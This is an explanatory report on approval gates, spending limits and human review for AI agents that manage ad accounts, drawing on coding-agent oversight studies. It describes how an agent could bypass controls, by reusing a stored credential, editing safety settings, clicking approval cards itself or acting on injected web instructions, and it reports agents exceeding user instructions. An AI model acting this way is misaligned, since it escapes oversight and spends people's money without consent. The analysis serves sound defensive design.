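The agent has its own tool for applying changes, `confirm_and_apply`, which does a dry run unless the agent sets `dry_run=false`. In an application that shows cards, AdLoop rejects the live call and returns the code `APPROVE_ON_CARD`, whether the user typed "go ahead" or a hidden instruction on a web page convinced the agent that the user had agreed. The agent can still do dry runs, so it can fix errors before a person looks at the change.

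Claude Code and some other applications can't show the card but support elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a connector ask the user a question directly. In these applications, AdLoop opens a dialog before every real change. If the user declines, nothing changes, and AdLoop instructs the agent to ask the user what they want rather than try again.

If an application has neither cards nor dialogs, the only option seems to be an older method, in which the agent shows the preview as text, waits for a "yes" and sets `dry_run=false` itself. The owner of an AdLoop workspace can also allow approval in chat where cards are available. In both cases the model decides whether the user has agreed, so an advertiser should find out which method their application uses before relying on the gate.

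The card also depends on the AI application to display it and pass on the click. An agent that controls the user's mouse or browser could probably click Apply itself.

An agent that can run programs has another way to bypass the controls in a self-hosted installation. AdLoop keeps its Google credential and safety settings in the same folder on the user's computer. As with Google's connector, the agent could use the credential in its own script. It could also edit the settings to remove a limit. When a setting forces a dry run, AdLoop's reply includes instructions for turning that setting off. The instructions are meant for the user, but the agent reads them first, and an agent told to change the budget to $45 might treat the setting as an error to fix.

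AdLoop Cloud should be safer in this respect, because its settings and its connection to Google are on AdLoop's servers, where programs on the user's computer can't reach them. But the advertiser has to trust another company with write access to the account.

### A confirmation that the agent fills in

An early version of AdLoop relied only on two calls, a preview followed by `confirm_and_apply` with the dry-run setting turned off. Like the `confirm=True` flag in another Google Ads connector, this sequence guards against accidental changes.

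But the agent sets `dry_run=false` itself, so the value shows only that the agent decided to go ahead. The user may have clearly approved the change. Or the agent may have taken "that looks good, but what about the other campaign?" as a yes, or lost track of which of three previews the user accepted. The connector receives the same request in each case, so after a loss, the advertiser couldn't tell from a record of that request whether anybody had agreed to the change.

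AdLoop has an optional setting, always on in AdLoop Cloud, that rejects a live change until the agent has completed a dry run of the same plan. This stops the agent from skipping the test, but the setting doesn't require a person's approval because the agent can make both the dry-run and live calls.

Vendors use the word "approval" for both designs. Markifact, another company with a Google Ads connector, holds each change until the user "reviews and approves it", according to ContentGrip's *Markifact adds Google Ads MCP with approval controls*. That could mean clicking a button or typing an answer. Adragent's *Confirm-before-apply* describes a system where some operations need only "yes" or "go" in the chat and others need a click on a Confirm button. This compromise is reasonable if every change that can spend money needs the click.

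### What an approval has to cover

An approval is useful only if it refers to one specific change. The shop owner who clicks Apply agrees to a $45 budget for one campaign in one account. The owner also assumes that the budget is still $30, that the reasons for the increase still hold, and that the change will happen only once.

| What the approval should fix | What could otherwise go wrong | What AdLoop documents |
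|---|---|---|
| The exact change | The agent shows $45 and sends $450 | Applies the plan with the ID from the preview |
| The account | An agency's agent changes the wrong client's account | Drafts for a named account, or for the default one |
| The current value | Somebody has changed the budget since the preview | Checks this for some operations, but mentions no check for budgets |
| A time limit | Somebody clicks on a card from last month | Mentions no general expiry for plans |
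| A single use | A repeated request creates two campaigns | Runs nothing if an earlier call has already claimed the plan |

Choosing the right account matters most to agencies. If the agent leaves out the account number, AdLoop uses the default account from its settings. An edit meant for another client's campaign would then probably fail, because that campaign doesn't exist in the default account. But a new campaign could end up in the wrong client's account. It would start paused, so a reviewer who checks the account name could still catch the error.

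A planned change needs a time limit because the reasons for it go out of date even when the budget stays the same. The agent may have proposed $45 because of last week's sales, and the boots may have sold out since. Adragent keeps a planned operation for up to 24 hours by default, and *Google Ads MCP* also holds its plans for a limited time. An agency that waits for clients to approve changes may need the full day, but an hour is enough for someone already in the chat.

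The software also has to enforce the time limit on an approval, because an old button can stay visible in a chat. Bernstein uses *approval cards* for risky software changes such as deleting files, and a clock outside the chat application determines when they expire. If someone clicks on an expired card, Bernstein rejects the change and records the rejection.

Single use matters less for a budget, since setting it to $45 twice has the same result as doing so once, unless somebody changed it in between. It matters a lot when an agent creates something and retries after receiving no answer. Reddit has no all-or-nothing requests, so part of a change can succeed. AdLoop then retires the plan and instructs the agent to read the account and draft only what is missing.

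### A colleague changes the budget first

At 11:00, the card shows an increase from $30 to $45. At 11:10, a colleague learns that the boots have nearly sold out and cuts the budget to $10 in Google's own interface. At 11:20, the owner returns and clicks Apply on the card, which still shows the old $30.

If the connector sends the request, Google accepts it, because $45 is a valid budget. The owner thinks they have approved a 50% increase, but the new budget is four and a half times what the colleague chose. If nobody notices for a month, the extra $35 a day allows $1,064 of extra spending on boots that the shop can't deliver.

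A check for stale data prevents this by storing the $30 with the plan. When the owner clicks Apply, the connector reads the budget again, finds $10 and stops without sending anything. The owner must then request a new preview, which shows an increase from $10 to $45 and gives them a reason to call the colleague. Nobody has to lock the campaign while the card is waiting.

AdLoop describes this check for edits to several extras that appear with ads, including promotions, phone numbers and additional links. The description also covers changes in Google Tag Manager, which controls tracking code on websites, and some Google Analytics settings, such as how long Google keeps data. If an image comes from a web address, AdLoop downloads it again before using it and stops if the image has changed.

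For a campaign budget, AdLoop documents only that the preview shows the current amount. A callout, a phrase of up to 25 characters below an ad, therefore seems better protected against this error than a budget. Until AdLoop adds a check, users can ask for a new draft whenever a budget card is more than a few minutes old.

The developer of such a check has to decide how much of the campaign to compare. If the connector rereads only the budget, it misses changes to the bid strategy that could make the larger budget a bad idea. If it compares everything, it blocks the budget change even if someone has only added a label. Versionx's *Plan / apply cookbook*, written for software updates and releases, describes storing fingerprints of a plan's prerequisites along with a time limit. For a budget change, sensible prerequisites might be the budget, the bid strategy, the conversion goal and whether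 the campaign is running. A colleague could still make a change between the check and the write, unless the platform itself does the comparison.

### Limits that don't depend on the reviewer

Somebody may click Apply without reading the card closely, so AdLoop also has limits in its code. The most important is a maximum daily budget, which is 50 per campaign by default. If the agent enters $450 instead of $45, AdLoop rejects the change.

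The limit becomes much weaker for a larger advertiser, because one number applies to every campaign. The shop in the earlier five-move example has a campaign with a budget of $800, so it would need a limit at least that high. Under that limit, all five moves toward the worse campaign would pass, and so would the $450 typing error. AdLoop also doesn't limit the account's total. Twenty campaigns with daily budgets of $50 add up to $1,000 a day, and Google could charge up to $2,000 on a busy day.

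The owner can also list operations that AdLoop should refuse completely, although the list starts empty. If the owner adds an operation to the list, AdLoop also blocks any plans for it that the agent has already drafted. An owner who becomes worried about an agent can therefore stop its pending changes without finding every open card.

Another rule is against combining "broad match" keywords with manual bidding. According to AdLoop, the developer added it after the AI used this combination and wasted money. Broad match is a Google Ads setting that lets a keyword trigger an ad on loosely related searches. A broad match keyword for winter boots might show the ad to somebody who wants to repair an old pair. Google's automated Smart Bidding can lower the bid for such a person, but with manual bidding the shop may pay its usual price for the click.

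The code enforces this rule only in part. AdLoop refuses to draft a new campaign that has broad keywords without Smart Bidding. When an agent adds the same keywords to an existing campaign, the preview marks them as dangerous but doesn't block them. An agent could build the forbidden combination in two steps if the person approving the second step ignored the warning.

Double confirmation depends even more on the AI. AdLoop flags removals and large budget increases with extra warnings, and "the AI is instructed to confirm twice". The table separates what the code enforces in each safeguard from what works only if the model follows its instructions.

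| Safeguard | Enforced by AdLoop's server | Left to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Rejects the agent's live call in applications with cards | Waiting for a "yes" in applications with neither cards nor dialogs |
| Maximum daily budget | Rejects anything above the limit | Nothing |
| Broad keywords without Smart Bidding | Refuses them in a new campaign | Drawing attention to the warning in an existing campaign |
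| Removals and large budget increases | Adds a warning | Asking a second time |
| Problems with conversion tracking | Warns in some cases | Checking the tracking before drafting a change |

AdLoop requires a double confirmation before it restricts a campaign to certain hours for the first time, where a mistake would mostly mean missed sales. Its documentation mentions no double confirmation for changing a campaign's conversion goal, although this can redirect all of the campaign's spending toward the wrong people. The preview for this change includes a note that Google's bidding will have to learn again.

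The card also can't correct a goal that was slightly wrong from the start. AdLoop has a tool that compares conversions in Google Ads with those in Google Analytics and calculates what the developer calls "the real cost-per-conversion". This can reveal broken tracking, but Google Analytics also counts people who would have bought without the ad. An owner could therefore check an agent's figures against both systems, approve a budget move and still lose money. Requiring a click for each move does at least slow the agent down.

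The same delay is a disadvantage when spending has to stop quickly, because pausing a campaign in AdLoop requires approval like any other change. Letting the agent pause campaigns without approval would solve this, but an agent with a wrong goal could then switch off a profitable campaign.

### Signed purchase mandates

Google can't see the owner's click on AdLoop's card. It receives a request with the user's authorization, and a request from a script using the same credential would look much the same. If the advertiser later disputes the spending, the evidence of approval is in AdLoop's records, which Google has no particular reason to trust.

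Online shops have the same problem when agents buy things. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 without buying it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

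Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates to help make that connection. To sign a record, software uses a secret key to calculate a code from the record's contents. Other companies can check which key produced the signature and whether anyone has altered the record. In a dispute, AP2's records can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received.

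A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the key approved those exact terms. It proves that a person approved them only if the agent can't use the key, and even then it doesn't prove that the person read them. A verified origin doesn't establish the quality of AdLoop's own software either. PyPI, the site that distributes it, verified that the October release came from the listed publisher, but warns on the same page that it doesn't audit packages for safety.

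Mandates are most useful when an agent exceeds its limits. If a signed record prohibits buying, a shop that checks the record at checkout can refuse the order. Even if the shop doesn't check, the user can prove that the agent had no permission.

The signature may work against the user when a purchase is within the limits but unwanted. Suppose the shop owner in the five-move example had signed a mandate to spend up to $1,000 a day at a reported return of at least 4. After the fifth move, the agent is spending exactly $1,000 a day at a reported return of 6.56, so it has followed every term. The ads bring in only 89 cents of new revenue per dollar spent, but the mandate is good evidence that the owner agreed to pay for them.

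The error in that case occurred when somebody turned "move budget to what works" into a number. Luitel proposes that the AI company keep the original request and that the user approve the structured limits before the agent starts. An investigator could then compare the two and see where the meaning changed. This would help the owner show what they had wanted, but the owner would also have approved the faulty translation.

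AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss from an unwanted purchase or how long each company has to keep its records. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies, so the shop, the AI company and the payment service could each comply and still leave the dispute over the shirt unresolved.

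## Permission prompts in coding agents and how well people review

AdLoop's card can ensure that a person clicks Apply, but not that they read the card first. The best data on how people answer an agent's requests come from coding agents such as Claude Code, which ask programmers for permission before running commands. No one seems to have published figures on how advertisers answer such requests or how many bad changes they catch, so applying the coding results to advertising is an inference.

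The closest advertising data concern the recommendations that ad platforms show their customers. In a survey of 500 marketers for the advertising company StackAdapt, 89% were comfortable with AI preparing changes for a person to approve, but only 6% said they almost always act on a platform's recommendations (PPC Land, 2026). *We Know What You Want* (2021) reports similarly low measured adoption by advertisers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, at 4.5% of bid recommendations and 3.8% of targeting recommendations.

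These low rates probably don't apply to agents. An advertiser can ignore a platform's suggestion for months, but an agent's request interrupts a task that the user started and wants finished. In that respect, an advertiser using an agent is more like a programmer using a coding agent.

### Programmers accept nearly everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

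Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its strongest evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, so they are willing to say no. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

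The comparison with plans is imperfect, though, because users may reject a harmless plan when they prefer another approach, while most single commands leave little to disagree about.

Other sources also suggest people don't read the prompts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. Similarly, a request to "upload the attached changes" to an advertising account could hide 400 new bids.

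### What an acceptance rate can't show

If an agent proposes 100 budget changes and 2 of them are bad, a perfect reviewer accepts 98, and someone who clicks Apply without looking accepts all 100. A reviewer who accepts 99 may have caught one bad change, or may have refused a good one and let both bad ones through.

In general,

acceptance rate = 1 − *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* is the share of bad proposals the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of good proposals the reviewer refuses. If 2% of proposals are bad, a reviewer who catches every bad one and refuses about 1% of the good ones has an acceptance rate of 97%. So does a reviewer who catches none of the bad ones and refuses about 3% of the good ones. An advertiser therefore can't use the acceptance rate alone to work out *c*, which measures how much protection the reviewer gives.

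The rise from 93% to 97% therefore doesn't prove that programmers became more careless. If newer models propose fewer bad commands, a careful reviewer will approve a larger share of commands. A very high approval rate can also occur without reviewer fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing model at OpenAI that approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

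A low acceptance rate is no better evidence of good judgement. When the property site Zillow introduced advertising auctions, it recommended bids to advertisers. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) found that half of those who didn't follow the recommendation got less value by experimenting with their own bids.

### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, which replaces many of the prompts with a check by a separate model. Harmless actions go ahead, but the model blocks any action that looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user has to approve actions manually again.

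In March tests by Anthropic, the check wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Advertising instructions are often just as vague. "Move budget to what works" could seem to authorise all five budget moves that cost the shop money in the earlier example.

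OpenAI built a similar check for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions, 720 of which would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 of those and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the refused actions, so only 3 reached a person. The model also refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, though real cases may be harder to recognise, judging by Anthropic's 17% figure. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that about 7% of chats under its own automatic review lead to any interruption.

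On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, a change that can affect advertisers who never write code. Claude may no longer ask for confirmation before activating a Meta campaign, even if it did in the summer, so advertisers have reason to test this again. Anthropic measured auto mode's error rates on coding work, so they don't show how well its check would judge a tenfold budget increase.

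### One dangerous command among routine ones

The simplest way to measure what share of bad proposals people catch is to plant known bad ones. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed.

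The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped very little in this test. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few hardest cases might do better, since the testers had been clicking through everything.

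Anthropic sells auto mode and gains if customers distrust manual approval. The testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, so some may have approved a dangerous-looking command because they assumed it was harmless there. An advertiser watching their own money would probably catch more.

The planted commands in this test were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, but a bad budget move based on reported ROAS can look sensible even after careful reading.

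Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

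People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the months before auto mode, found that programmers do this more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. That is plausible, but the interruption rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't measure how many bad turns users failed to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32% of cases, was to give Claude missing technical information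 or correct it.

Interrupting an agent works best when a mistake shows up while the person is still watching. Faulty code often fails within seconds, but an advertising agent that has set the wrong budget reports success, and the poor sales may take a week to appear.

In an Anthropic study of almost a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic warns that its findings may not hold in other fields. An advertising agent could take few actions judged irreversible and still lose a lot of money, because resetting a budget doesn't recover what the platform has already spent.

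### People with no software background

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software and so were more like a typical small advertiser. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and small purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them.

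The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of the unrequested ones and refused about 6% of the necessary ones. Their overall acceptance rate was thus about 73%, far below that of programmers.

They were much better at rejecting some kinds of unrequested action than others. About a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass or $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which sounds helpful and costs nothing. A budget increase for a campaign that seems to be doing well also sounds helpful, so reviewers may approve one that nobody requested.

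People caught far more bad actions in this study than in Anthropic's test, and the study's design may explain much of the difference. More than a third of the actions were bad, so participants soon had a reason to be suspicious. There were only 18 requests, and each described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. In an advertising account where 2 in 100 changes are bad, a reviewer may go weeks without seeing a bad one.

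Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Yan assigned some of these participants separately, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable. Still, a spending limit or a "never" rule lets the user decide in advance, while an "ask me before spending" rule only postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else.

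### Errors that pass the checks

The study closest to the problem of a slightly wrong goal comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and could miss problems.

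Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An advertiser would therefore learn very little from asking reviewers whether they are sure.

A good reported ROAS works like a passed check, because it gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so this doesn't prove that slower review finds more errors. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For advertising, this suggests choosing a reviewer who knows the shop's margins, stock and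 regular customers over one who mainly knows the agent.

In some tasks the agent's error made the checks fail visibly, which may have briefly sharpened people's attention. When the next task contained a hidden error, they caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just caught a tenfold budget error will check the next request carefully and later ones less carefully.

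### Features that researchers have tested

A better display can speed up review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the user and agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and they got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

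*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. The agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through a plan, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that did occur.

| Feature | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 or more prompts |
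| Supervision through a plan | Chen and colleagues saw fewer problematic actions, but no equal gain in stopping them |
| A list of requirements and assumptions | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw faster review with about the same accuracy |
| Knowledge of the subject | Dissanayake and colleagues saw advanced programmers fix more hidden errors than beginners |
| Rules set to "ask" | Yan saw people block fewer unrequested actions |

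Good evidence supports reducing the number of prompts, but that isn't enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

An advertiser also has to choose which changes can skip approval. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes a week, and the connector applies the 90 smallest without asking, within fixed limits. Reviewing the other ten for three minutes each takes a person half an hour. Because small changes can add up to a large shift, the connector should total the changes to each campaign and request approval when the week's sum passes a threshold.

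### A request worth reading

Other features seem sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether they help people catch bad advertising changes. The most obvious is showing the old and new values side by side. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while before-and-after views give the reviewer much more information. Showing "$100 → $1,000" makes an extra zero easy to see, but the same view doesn't help a reviewer notice that a $160 increase is based on a bad measure.

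For the first of the five budget moves, a useful request might read:

- Raise campaign A from $200 to $360 a day and cut campaign B from $800 to $640.
- This moves about $4,900 a month. Google may spend up to $720 on A in a single day.
- A's ads appear on searches for the shop's own name, so many of these buyers might have come anyway. Nobody has run a holdout test.
- B's buyers often take a week to decide, so its latest sales figures are incomplete.

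The last two points are the evidence against the change, and they give the reviewer a reason to refuse it that isn't on the dashboard. They need to appear, but an agent that has rated its proposal as good may leave them out. The connector could add some of this evidence automatically, such as whether a campaign targets the company's name and when it last had a holdout test.

The agent's own explanation deserves less space. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's reasonable-looking process. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its checking model so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In the StackAdapt survey, 35% of marketers said a clear explanation of a change would make them more willing to delegate, about as many as wanted a predicted impact or a trial on a small budget. A human reviewer could read the figures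 first and the explanation afterwards.

Reviewers also need time and the authority to reject a change. Of the marketers in the survey, 79% felt moderate or strong pressure to use more AI, and 17% said nobody was clearly accountable when AI made a poor decision. An employee whose manager tracks the hours AI saves has little reason to delay a change that might be fine. An agency could at least stop treating rejections as delays and hold each rejected change until someone has answered the reviewer's objection.

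An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch bad requests by planting some, as Anthropic did. The connector has to block these requests even if the reviewer approves them. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. Some of the planted requests should contain an extra zero, and others should move money toward a campaign that looks good only on the dashboard, because a reviewer may catch nearly all of the first kind and almost none of the second.

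## A media-buying agent shut down after two days and the case for limits

In Digiday's *‘We got scared’*, an anonymous advertising technology executive describes how a company built an agent that bought advertising for clients and shut it down after two days. The company doubted that its staff would catch the agent's mistakes.

### From order to live campaign

The agent did the work of a trafficker, the person who turns a client's order into a running campaign. It read each insertion order, a document in which an advertiser or agency sets out what it wants to buy. It then built the campaign in the company's own buying platform, set it live and started optimising it. The ads ran mostly on internet-connected television, with publishers that included ABC, ESPN and Fox. The company took only a few days to build the agent, which used GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

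The test took place in February, probably in 2025, on a handful of real client orders, without the clients' knowledge. The executive reasoned that the clients' campaigns already involved a lot of automation and that the company would have paid for any overspending. That protected the clients from paying too much, but not from other errors, such as a campaign reaching the wrong audience in the week of a product launch.

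The agent spent a few thousand dollars at once, and the company got scared. The executive said "we'd be out of business" if it added a zero, or made a mistake overnight or over a weekend.

The executive reported no errors and thought the agent worked. The company shut it down because of what an error could cost, and couldn't have learned much from a two-day test about how often errors would happen. Even 100 purchases without a mistake would be consistent with an error rate of about 3%.

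A simple check in code could have removed some of the fear. An insertion order normally states a total, so software can refuse any campaign with a higher budget, which prevents a $5,000 order from becoming a $50,000 campaign. The check fails if the software relies on the agent's reading of the total and the agent misreads it. To avoid this, a person could type in the total separately, which takes a few seconds per order. The company instead went back to having people do the whole job.

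### Four thousand purchases in two days

The company receives most of each month's orders in the last week of the previous month. The executive expected about 4,000 orders, maybe more, within roughly two days, and thought the agent could in theory have handled half of them.

Checking 4,000 purchases at three minutes each would take 200 hours, which is more than twelve people could finish in two eight-hour days, even if they did nothing else. Each person would check about 320 purchases and would pass the fiftieth in the third hour. After fifty prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

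Checking everything can still be worth it. If a campaign takes 15 minutes to build by hand, 4,000 of them take 1,000 hours. Reviewing an agent's versions at three minutes each takes 200 hours, which saves 800. But a trafficker can change a budget in under a minute, so a three-minute review of an agent's budget change takes longer than making the change by hand. The complaint that approvals cancel out the benefit of automation is fair for small, frequent edits but much weaker for new campaigns.

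The company could also review only the largest 5% of purchases and spend ten minutes on each. That would take 33 hours, or about two people. Someone could then check a random 300 of the remaining 3,800, which would take another 15 hours. If 1% of those 3,800 purchases contained an error, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. This check may happen after spending has started, so the company needs another way to keep the loss on an unreviewed purchase small.

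### What an agent may do alone

Under graded authority, an agent acts freely within limits, asks a person before exceeding them, and can't do some things at all. Glama's *Governance & Autonomy Framework* describes one developer's version for a Google Ads connector. The agent can read reports freely but needs approval for any change by default, and users can choose to make some changes themselves. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* applies the same idea outside advertising, with the example of an agent about to approve a $125,000 vendor payment.

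The table uses invented amounts for an example shop that spends $1,000 a day. A real advertiser would choose its own according to its margins and how much it could afford to lose.

| Action | What remains after undoing it | Agent alone | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read reports | Nothing | Always | – |
| Create a paused campaign | Nothing | Up to five a day | A person approves |
| Pause a campaign | Missed sales | Always, with an immediate alert | A person approves the restart |
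| Cut a budget | Missed sales | Up to 15% a day | A person approves |
| Raise a budget | Money already spent | Up to 15% a day | A person approves |
| Activate a campaign | Money already spent | Budgets up to $20 a day | A person approves |
| Change a conversion goal | Money spent on the wrong people | Never | A person approves every change |
| Delete a campaign | The deletion may be final | Never | Forbidden |
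| Change these limits | Whatever the agent did in the meantime | Never | Forbidden |

Any change to the conversion goal needs approval, however much money is involved, because no budget limit would catch a bad change. The agent can pause a campaign without asking, and if it pauses a good one, the alert lets someone restart it the same morning.

These rules need to be enforced at a point that all the agent's requests must pass through. Customers of the vendor AdCrunch approve a plan before an agent builds it, but the company's documentation, *Campaign plans*, warns that this approval is "not a lock on the ad account". The Meta tools don't check the plan, so an agent can use them to create a campaign from a line in the plan that nobody has approved.

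### Fifteen percent a day

A rise of 15% looks harmless, and a reviewer would probably approve it. But after *n* daily rises of the same size, a budget that started at *B* has become

*B* × 1.15ⁿ.

That is about seven times the original budget after 14 days and more than ten times after 17, so the agent has added the zero the executive feared without breaking the limit. If the limit applies to each change rather than each day, the agent can do the same in one morning with 17 changes.

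A limit over a longer period slows this down. The next table shows the highest budget an agent could reach from $100 a day if nobody stepped in.

| Limit on increases | After 14 days | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a day | $708 | About $251,000 |
| 15% a day, and 30% above the budget a week earlier | $169 | $816 |
| 15% a day, and 30% above the last budget a person approved | $130 | $130 |

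Increases still compound under the weekly limit, because each week's higher budget becomes the base for the next. Measuring increases from the last budget a person approved avoids this. At $130 the agent has to ask for approval, and the person sees the whole increase instead of only the latest step.

Limits on single campaigns, like AdLoop's, don't cap the account's total spending, so the shop in the illustration could also set a maximum of, say, $1,200 a day across all its campaigns.

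An account limit would not have stopped the five budget moves in the earlier example, since the total stayed at $1,000. The agent moved $160, $128, $102, $82 and $66. A weekly limit of $200 on moves between campaigns would have allowed only the first. The shop would have lost $240 a day in new sales instead of about $807. The agent would still have been pursuing the wrong goal, but the owner would have had a week to notice the drop in sales before the agent could move more money.

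### Buyers who refuse, buyers who set caps

Some media buyers won't let a language model buy ads at all. Christopher Francia of the agency Attention Arc explains why in Digiday's *The case against AI agents for programmatic ad buying*. He expects a model to make things up, and thinks setting up a campaign involves too many conditions that nobody can specify in advance. His agency does use AI for ideas, summaries and chores such as copying a campaign template ten times with changes to each copy. Francia also objects that language models are far too slow for ad auctions, which allow perhaps 100 milliseconds for a response. That objection doesn't apply to an agent that leaves the bidding to existing software.

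The cost of a rare error is a better reason to refuse. Suppose an agent saves $10 of staff time on each $5,000 order, or $40,000 a month across 4,000 orders. If someone adds an extra zero to an order and nobody notices until the money is spent, the error costs $45,000. One such error a month, beyond those people would have made anyway, wipes out the savings. But if software stops spending at 10% above the order, the same error costs at most $500, and it would take 80 of them to use up the savings. The risk of a rare error is therefore a good reason to refuse an agent that has no limits, but a much weaker reason to refuse one with a spending limit.

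The drug company Bayer uses spending caps and requires people to approve any change an AI agent recommends. Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying* (2026) reports that the caps keep bots from overusing established data providers. Glenniss Richards, who runs digital media activation at Bayer, told Digiday that a bot would naturally favour providers with a long record of results. Her team was trying to test new partners, but the money wasn't reaching them.

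Bayer's problem is a real example of a slightly wrong goal. A new partner can't build up a record of good results if the bot gives it no money, so the established providers keep looking like the better choice. Capping the established providers' share leaves money for the tests even if the bot would spend it elsewhere. Richards didn't disclose the size of the caps or how well they work, and she still wants a person overseeing the bot. The agency OMD similarly saw potential for agents to make optimisation decisions in the second half of 2026, but with a person signing off.

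There is less evidence for letting agents buy ads without approval for each change than the arithmetic might suggest. PubMatic, which sells a platform for this kind of buying, told investors in May that it had run more than 30 fully autonomous campaigns, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. That count isn't evidence that the campaigns did better or cost less.

Butler/Till, an agency that used Claude to negotiate with PubMatic's selling agent, reported a quick deal and lower prices than it expected. It attributed the lower prices partly to buying through fewer intermediaries, which a person could also do. The agency also benefits from claiming to have made the first purchase of this kind.

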